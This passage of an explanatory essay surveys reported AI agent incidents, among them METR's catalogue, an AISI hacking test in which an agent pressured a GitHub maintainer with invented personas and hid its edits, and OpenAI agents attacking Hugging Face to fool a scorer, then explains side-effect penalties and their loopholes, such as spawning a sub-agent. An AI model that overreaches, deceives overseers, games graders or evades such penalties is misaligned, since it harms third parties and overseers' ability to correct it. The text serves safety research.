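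That limit is more urgent for some systems than for others. Byrnes is writing about future AI with human-like motivation and greater-than-human abilities, and declines to comment on language models. The IT manager can show the orchestrator's reports to a colleague who hasn't been talking to it and ask what the reports leave out.

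## What AI agents have done beyond their tasks

Most of the evidence about real agents dates from 2026. By then agents could do damage outside their tests, and some of the organisations running them had begun to publish what went wrong. These accounts help show whether agents seek power, as the argument about open-ended goals predicts, or just push too hard to finish their assigned tasks.

### METR's catalogue

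METR collects incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue began with METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, and in June it contained 44 incidents. METR found 18 while testing models that AI companies had shared with it, took 24 from public documents, and received two from companies that stayed anonymous. It believes most of the public cases happened in real use, not in tests.

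Each incident gets one score for overreach and another for deception, which covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. If the orchestrator in the server move used a forgotten password to open the payroll server and told the manager, that would be overreach alone. If it also left this out of its report, it would score on deception too. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within its task, and in the highest it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involve this model, so it is partly grading its own behaviour.

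In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The catalogue shows what kinds of overreach occur, but we can't use it to estimate how often they occur because it isn't a random sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, which may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' conduct. Companies may also have missed or kept quiet about much worse incidents.

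METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Two much larger incidents followed in July.

### Attacks on real people during a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers one cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse for hacking. Nobody told the agents not to approach real people.

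In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people.

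The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. A member of the public opened some of the code, but in an isolated environment built for suspicious programs. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. The agents never tried to break out of AISI's own test environment.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
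|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overreached in 21% of its runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. It also left public notes offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used its accounts. The other five models did not overreach in any of their 44 runs, but they could still be prone to it. If each run had a 5% chance of overreach, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

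According to AISI, the agents overreached because they were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and overreached anyway, so the mistake can't fully explain the behavior.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic followed up by replaying the test from one point in the transcript to examine whether the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models in similar conditions, so the set-up alone doesn't explain the attack. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, not to the challenge as a whole.

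In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. Kumari reports that in the follow-up, Mythos 5 continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real and unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but in its reasoning it also frequently treated real targets as simulated, so confusion may have played a part.

### The Hugging Face incident

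ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The instructions ruled out getting the flag any other way. The agents could install software through an internal service, but OpenAI intended them to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

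Many of the tasks had no permitted solution. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% cannot be solved using the intended weakness. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked them for ideas. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked for six days on OpenAI's premises to reconstruct what followed, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

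OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

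Most of the agents already had the right flag when they attacked Hugging Face. They had found it by cheating, and they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject the flag. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

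Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label the attackers' motives, allowing several per attacker.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
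| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or records. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the labels, was also one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

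Through the board, one agent with an unusually large budget also became an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. It divided the work of fooling the scorer among hundreds of other agents, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Once the attack was under way, it asked some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the benchmark. They found none, and the orchestrator seems to have lost interest in the attack.

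More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack on Hugging Face took part, although many wrote that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it now had authorisation.

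Some agents did refuse. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agreed to drop it. However, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

### How a blocked step becomes a sub-plan

The incidents above involved hacking tests, but agents have overreached similarly on ordinary tasks. Fourney and colleagues described an early case in their 2024 paper on Magentic-One. Their agents were carrying out errands on simulated websites, but a configuration error prevented them from logging in to one. The agents kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password.

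In a few other cases, the same agents tried to recruit people to help. They attempted to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. They failed because they lacked the accounts or tools, or because someone watching stopped them. Nobody had asked for any of this, but an orchestrator that adds a sub-plan whenever a step fails treats resetting a password as an ordinary repair. Its loop of planning and checking progress does not distinguish repairs within the task's scope from those outside it.

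OpenAI traces the Hugging Face incident back to similar beginnings, during training in May. Different agents took these steps, and each made use of whatever access it could find:

```
12 May     an agent lacks a file and leaves a note asking others for it
26 May     an agent reaches the internet without permission
26 June    agents gain administrator rights over the software service
4 July     heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable
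```

Training may have strengthened the habit. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the original through the testing interface, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

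Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a later OpenAI disclosure about a model in training that had to deploy a program on a cryptocurrency test network. The model needed test tokens, which have no monetary value, and couldn't get them in the normal way. It took them from a stranger's account after reasoning about whether this was ethical and concluding that the funds were effectively abandoned. Its final report didn't mention where the tokens came from.

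Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* covers three more cases from the same disclosure:

- A government website refused a model's request for data on hospital beds. The model kept trying until it got past the refusal, and downloaded records covering 24 years.
- A model looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system and made changes there. It still had access after their reversal, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell its evaluators.
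- A model that knew it had no permission to use the web reached it through outside services. It continued to develop this route after finding another way to answer the question, and even after finishing the task.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Four causes recur in these accounts. Most incidents involve more than one, and none of the four explains them all.

| Cause | A case it fits | A case it does not explain |
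|---|---|---|
| Unclear or faulty task | AISI's runs in which the prompt wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed | AISI's runs in which the agent had the instructions it needed |
| Authority wider than the task | AISI's open internet access, which agents needed only for downloading tools | Hugging Face, where agents had no permission to use the internet |
| Persistence after a blocked step | The suspended account, the test tokens and the hospital data | The agent that kept working on its internet route after its task was over |
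| Seeking resources | The 66 of 100 attackers that wanted infrastructure or credentials | The suspended account, where the agents only wanted to log in |

Persistence is the most common way agents have gone beyond their tasks. OpenAI measured it in the Hugging Face incident. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At most about 15 of the other 700 tasks came up there.

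The earlier formula for when seeking power is worthwhile may explain why impossible tasks have this effect. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0. An agent that follows the rules on an impossible task scores 0, the same as if it broke them and still failed, so only its objection to breaking them counts against trying. An agent with a weak objection of 0.02 would break the rules if that had more than a 2% chance of working. If it could get 0.3 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, it would need more than a 32% chance. OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward this kind of report.

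### Power, or just the task?

Single-minded task completion explains most of what the agents did. The AISI agents were trying to get the protected data, and almost all the Hugging Face attackers were trying to pass a benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. The unappointed orchestrator also treated the attack as a sub-plan and stopped pursuing it when it no longer seemed likely to help, whereas an agent seeking access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

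The agents were also surprisingly willing to stop running. Wijk and colleagues describe several running experiments that were likely to crash or end their own runs, because the results would help others on the board. One had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance of passing, until other agents persuaded it to go ahead. Agents are usually expected to preserve themselves because they can't reach their goals otherwise. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so continuing to run was worth little to them. That is consistent with the usual argument, but it doesn't explain why they cared about other agents' scores. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation probably grew out of training agents to work in teams.

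Other behaviour fits the theory of power-seeking better. Some agents on the board stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group later. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents wanted these things before they had a particular use for them. The model that kept improving its internet route after its task was over may be another example, though a habit learned in training would look the same from outside. The accounts do not establish a plan to hold long-term power over people in either case.

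Why an agent overreaches may not matter much to the people it harms. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents need no agenda of their own to cause damage. But the cause does affect the remedy. An agent that overreaches because it can't complete its task may stop if it can report that the task is impossible and still do well. An agent that has learned to collect access has a reason to continue even on tasks it can solve.

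### From test rates to ordinary use

The rates in these tests don't carry over to ordinary use, because AISI and OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that the public versions of the models have. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The tasks were also unusual because they called for hacking and many were impossible, and the agents that drove the Hugging Face attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A short task such as rearranging a spreadsheet gives an assistant few of the same reasons to misbehave.

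Even a low rate of overreach can produce many incidents. If an agent overreached in 1% of tests and safeguards cut that by a factor of 100, a million similar tasks would still produce about 100 cases. Safeguards also help only when they are running. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but didn't use them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what to look for.

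Nobody has a reliable incident rate for ordinary use either, because incidents can be counted only if someone notices them. One model took the test tokens on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this on 25 September. According to Financiarul, OpenAI found three of the four June cases only in August or September, and an AI model meant to check the hospital task didn't consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

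## Objectives that limit side effects

An agent can take far too many resources even when its task has a clear end point. In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine turns the planet into computers to prove a single conjecture. Turner explains that such a machine looks for the plan most likely to succeed, and that leaving resources for people would make success less likely.

The orchestrator that kept testing the records could always add another sub-plan. Suppose the finished move is worth 1,000 units to the company. A test that raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 9 units of expected value, and the next test adds only 0.9. If each test uses 2 units' worth of other people's time and equipment, the orchestrator should run one and stop. But if its objective includes only whether the records are readable, it has no reason to skip the second test or to avoid borrowing the payroll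 server to run it. A Friday deadline limits how long the orchestrator can test, but not how many machines it uses before then. Even an agent that settles for "good enough" may choose a plan that uses far more resources than it needs, as an earlier section explained.

One remedy is to make the objective include the agent's effects on things outside its task. Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers have looked for a general measure of how much an agent has changed the world.

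### Charging an agent for change

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the agent's total reward as

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state we compare it with. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized.

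The penalty should stop an agent from breaking a vase on its way across a room, but not from breaking eggs for an omelette. Suppose either task is worth 10, breaking something counts as a deviation of 1, and walking round the vase loses 1 because it takes longer. With β = 3, the agent walks round the vase, because that scores 9 and breaking it scores 7. It still makes the omelette, because that scores 7 and doing nothing scores 0. If β were below 1, it would break the vase, and if β were above 10, it would not make the omelette.

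A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ is a discount for delay, and the maximum is over all ways of acting. With γ = 1, this is just the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The deviation is then 1 − R(s; s′), which has a serious flaw. Suppose the server move requires deleting the old copy of the records. The baseline is then out of reach for good, so the deviation is already at its maximum of 1, and the orchestrator pays nothing extra for wiping payroll's archive as well.

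Relative reachability fixes this by asking how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose only the old copy and the payroll archive matter, and the orchestrator can erase either one but can't restore it. This gives four states, all reachable at the start. Erasing the old copy leaves two reachable, for a deviation of 2/4 = 0.5. Erasing the archive too leaves one and raises the deviation to 0.75, so the orchestrator now has a reason to spare the archive.

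The added penalty shrinks with each loss, though. If there were ten such archives, wiping the first would add 0.5 and wiping the tenth only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help, but someone has to choose the weights.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies some auxiliary goals besides the task, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

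```
reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|
scale   = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)
```

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking an action, and "nothing" means not acting. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designer used for the goals.

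The table gives invented values for three auxiliary goals in the server move.

| Action | Restore old data | Run payroll | Install software | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy the records at night | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Delete the old copy | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Take control of all forty machines | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0.40 |

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every goal. Under their method, taking control has the highest penalty even though it makes every goal easier. Relative reachability would not penalise taking control, because it counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

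The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, hoping that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one. This is plausible when one action makes many goals harder to achieve, as spilling paint does in a factory.

Comparing an action with a single step of doing nothing can miss the action's later effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 250. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it now secures the 250, but waiting is still worth 249 because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1. If we instead compare disabling the switch with continuing to do nothing, which soon gets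 the agent switched off, the penalty is about 250. Researchers call this longer comparison an inaction rollout.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do it:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

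F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, so most of the bonus usually depends on the state the agent leaves behind.

This gives the agent a reason to preserve things that would disappear anyway, such as food that somebody is about to eat. To remove that incentive, the paper replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of the number of steps from the actual state and the number from the baseline. Suppose restoring last month's data would take three steps from the actual state and five from the baseline. With γ = 0.9, the agent's reward for that task is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and making the restoration quicker wouldn't raise it. If the data would be gone in the baseline, the agent gets no reward for keeping it. In a world without chance, the modified reward gives the same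 incentives as relative reachability.

### Compared with what?

All these methods need a baseline, and a bad one can lead an agent to cause harm that it would not cause without a penalty. Suppose the old server's disk will fail on Thursday, destroying the customer records unless the orchestrator has already copied them to the new server. A colleague also plans to permanently delete an obsolete mailing list on Wednesday. The orchestrator earns a reward of 10 as soon as the disk has failed and the records are safe.

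| Baseline | World used for comparison | What the orchestrator gains by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Monday, when the list and the records both exist | Save the records, and stop the colleague |
| Inaction | The orchestrator never acted, so both are gone | Save the records, collect the 10, then delete them |
| Stepwise inaction | The orchestrator skipped only its latest action | Save the records and leave the list alone |

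Suppose the orchestrator receives a penalty of 1 for each day on which the list or the records differ from the baseline. With the starting state as baseline, the missing list adds a penalty of 30 over a month, which the orchestrator can avoid by locking the colleague's account. With the inaction baseline, the surviving records count as the difference. The orchestrator scores 10 − 30 = −20 if it keeps them for a month, and about 10 if it deletes them as soon as the reward arrives.

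The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the orchestrator takes it. Saving the records brings a penalty of 1, which leaves 9. From then on, the records' survival is part of the baseline, so deleting them would bring a new penalty. The colleague deletes the list whatever the orchestrator does, so that deletion adds no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated both faults in 2018 in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, though this did not help them reach their goal. In another, the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Most versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt when the baseline was inaction. The exceptions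 were mainly versions that penalised only irreversible losses, because lifting the vase then brought no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, every version behaved well in both worlds.

The 2020 paper illustrates a different weakness of the stepwise baseline with an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Similarly, suppose the orchestrator in the server move must open a port in the company's firewall to copy the records, and an intruder will find the port by the weekend if it stays open. An inaction rollout predicts the break-in and penalizes the orchestrator for opening the port, even if it plans to close it later. Once the port is open, the baseline includes the break-in, because that is what happens if the orchestrator does nothing, so leaving the port open adds no further penalty.

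For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. The orchestrator would then close the port, but the same baseline can also make it delete the records it has saved. Both actions return the world to how it would have been without the orchestrator, and the comparison alone can't show that people want only the first.

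"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage it from spilling a passenger's coffee, since inaction would wreck the car anyway. If the orchestrator is halfway through converting names in a live database, stopping may be the most damaging option.

### The original experiments

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in 2019 in five gridworlds, and checked each design choice by changing it.

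| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushed a crate into a corner for good; bumped into a person; disabled its off switch |
| Full method | None |
| Starting state as baseline | Disabled its off switch; blocked a pallet that was already moving |
| Inaction as baseline | Rescued a vase, then put it back in danger |
| Charges for losses only | Disabled its off switch |
| Relative reachability, with inaction as baseline | Disabled its off switch; put the vase back |

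The full method used a stepwise inaction baseline, penalties for both gains and losses, and nine-step rollouts. It also had a perfect model of its environment, which no orchestrator has.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested agents with exact and estimated future-task bonuses. When they computed the bonus exactly, the version with a baseline caused no side effects and never interfered with the sushi. In the largest world, which had three boxes that the agent could get stuck, the exact calculation ran out of memory, so they used a neural network to estimate the bonus. The agent then caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

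In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a harder test using SafeLife, a set of games in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier worlds. They rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns and counted the damage to green patterns unrelated to the task. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. The table compares the result with the same learning method without a penalty.

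| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The method helped on every task, though only modestly on the last. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state did much better there, because nothing in that world moved by itself. In the world where cells appeared at random, the crude penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning reward. The newer method also failed when the penalty was heavy, because the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, so these results don't show how well the method would work in an unfamiliar one.

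### Tests since 2025

Few researchers have tried such penalties on the language-model agents that companies now use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argued that impact measures worked only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still used the stepwise baseline from 2019. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language models have mostly studied side effects when evaluating a finished agent, not when deciding what to reward.

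The closest recent relative of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score a proposed action. The agent pays for choosing an action whose scores differ from those of a cautious default:

score = U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|.

U(a) is how much the agent favours the action, and qᵢ is overseer i's score. After each action, the weight λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss measures the harm done, α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless actions undo the increase from one harmful one.

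Overman and Bayati tried this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as stealing or betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of a smaller model acted as overseers.

| Version | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
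| Penalty, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations without losing reward. Overman and Bayati describe this reduction as halving. The figures are averages of only ten runs per version, and the rewards varied by about seven points between runs.

Two features of the setup did a good deal to help the penalty work. The cautious default was always the option with the fewest violations, as judged by separate calls to the model that was playing, and the controller learned after every move whether that move had done harm. The IT manager, by contrast, may not learn that the invoices have failed until the end of the month. Overman and Bayati add that a method for controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

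*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for one kind of harm. Two agents worked on shared code, each with its own task and files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer was unavailable, and the file's owner often made the change as a favour. In the tasks below, the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent third team, although a safe alternative always existed. Each row covers 200 tasks with GPT-6-Luna as both agents, and the last column is the product of the other two.

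| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harming the third team | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Agents learn which edited files were involved in a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Agents learn which change caused a failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the harm, partly by making the agents less helpful. Telling the agents exactly what had gone wrong reduced harm almost as much while they helped more often. This doesn't test a general impact measure, since somebody had to know about the third team to write the penalty. In the orchestrator's case, nobody had thought of the invoices, so nobody could have written a penalty for them.

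### Penalties on empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can change its environment, so it seems a natural basis for a penalty. There are two ways to use it, and their aims are nearly opposite.

Destroying things usually leaves an agent with fewer options, so a designer could discourage damage by penalizing the agent whenever it lowers its empowerment below the baseline. This penalty can miss damage that replaces one reachable state with another, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Suppose the orchestrator can reach states A, B, C and D, which gives it log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. It then does something that makes D unreachable and a new state, E, reachable. Its empowerment is still 2 bits, so it receives no penalty, even if D was the only state in which the company could restore its old invoices. Relative reachability would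 give a penalty of 1/5 for losing one of the five states. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which may leave its empowerment unchanged even though the sushi is gone.

A designer worried about power might instead have the agent keep its own empowerment low while doing its task. In the earlier example, the orchestrator had 4 bits of empowerment when it controlled two machines and 80 when it controlled forty. If the move is worth 10 points and the penalty is 0.5 points per bit, the orchestrator scores 8 with two machines and −30 with forty.

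Critics reply that an agent needs some control to do anything useful. At 3 per bit, even two machines would incur a penalty of 12, and the orchestrator wouldn't start the move. In this example, a wide range of penalties would restrain the orchestrator without stopping the work, but the range would be much narrower for a task that needs broad access. One suggested compromise is to penalise empowerment only over parts of the world that are irrelevant to the task, such as the other thirty-eight machines, though the designer then has to specify which parts those are.

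Low empowerment isn't the same as low impact, either. If the orchestrator permanently breaks a machine that it could have put in four different states, it loses 2 bits of empowerment, and this penalty would reward it for the damage. Turner and colleagues also objected in 2019 that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. For example, adding one command that restarts all forty machines at once could change the orchestrator's empowerment over a single action, although it could already restart them one by one.

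### Building a helper to avoid the penalty

Stuart Armstrong described a loophole in penalties on an agent's abilities. The agent can build a second agent, and the penalty may not cover the second agent's abilities.

Suppose the orchestrator is penalised for changes in its ability to restore data, run payroll and install software, and each ability starts at 10. It considers starting a sub-agent with control of all forty machines. If the sub-agent will carry out any order, the orchestrator's own ability rises to 14 on each goal, and the penalty is 12/30 = 0.4, the same as for taking control itself. But if the sub-agent will only work on the server move, the orchestrator can't use it to run payroll or pursue the other goals. Its ability stays at 10 on each, and the penalty is zero. The objective therefore favours the sub-agent that the orchestrator can't redirect, although both sub-agents have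 the same power over the company's machines.

An inaction rollout might catch some of this. If the rollout predicts that the sub-agent will wipe payroll's archive next week, the orchestrator's ability to run payroll falls, and the orchestrator is penalized for starting the sub-agent. But the penalty would stay at zero if a sub-agent took control of the machines while leaving the orchestrator able to do exactly what it could do before. Once the sub-agent is running, the stepwise baseline offers little further protection, because the sub-agent carries on whether or not the orchestrator acts.

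An orchestrator normally works by delegating. AOrchestra's orchestrator could only delegate or finish, so a penalty that left out its sub-agents' effects would miss nearly everything it did. A better measure would treat the orchestrator and all its sub-agents as one agent, and compare the world with one in which none of them had started. It would also have to cover whatever they leave behind, such as a job in a server's scheduler. Penalizing each sub-agent separately isn't enough, because twenty of them could each use a little of the network and together stop the phones from working.

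Choudhury and colleagues found something similar with instructions instead of penalties. Without extra instructions, an agent did the other a favour on 86% of tasks. When the researchers told the agents to send requests only to the reviewer, direct requests stopped, but the file owners read the requests in a shared channel and still did favours on 61% of tasks. About 44% of the favours on trap tasks did harm, as before. When the researchers instead told agents to edit only what their own tasks required, the favours stopped. These agents were equals, not an orchestrator and its sub-agents, but the result shows that restricting the agent that requests an action may not stop another agent from taking it.

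### Choosing among ordinary plans

All these penalties require a measure of harm. Jessica Taylor's paper on "quantilizers" proposed a method that doesn't. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser takes the most profitable plan it can find, however strange. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that human traders follow, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it behaves like the ordinary traders, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to always taking the best plan in the collection.

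The limit on harm follows from how the quantilizer picks. If p is the probability of a plan among ordinary ones, then

```
probability of choosing the plan  ≤  p / q
expected harm                     ≤  ordinary expected harm / q
```

With q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as usual, so expected harm is at most ten times its ordinary level. This limit holds even if nobody has specified what the harm is. If one in every 1,000 ordinary plans for moving the records would wipe payroll, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1% of the time, even if all of them rank in the best tenth. A maximiser would choose one every time if it ranked first. The quantilizer gives up some performance, since its plan is on average better than 95% of ordinary plans but not the best.

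The limit becomes much weaker if the agent chooses step by step, as an orchestrator does. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps: the orchestrator obtains a password it doesn't need, keeps it after the task, and uses it on the payroll server. An ordinary administrator takes each step one time in ten, given the chance, so all three happen one time in 1,000. If each step also ranks as the best tenth of the options at that moment, an orchestrator that applies q = 0.1 three times takes all three every time, which makes the harm 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as usual.

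To keep the overall factor at 10, the orchestrator has to be less selective at each step:

| Number of choices | q at each choice | Greatest increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.46 | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.89 | 10 times |

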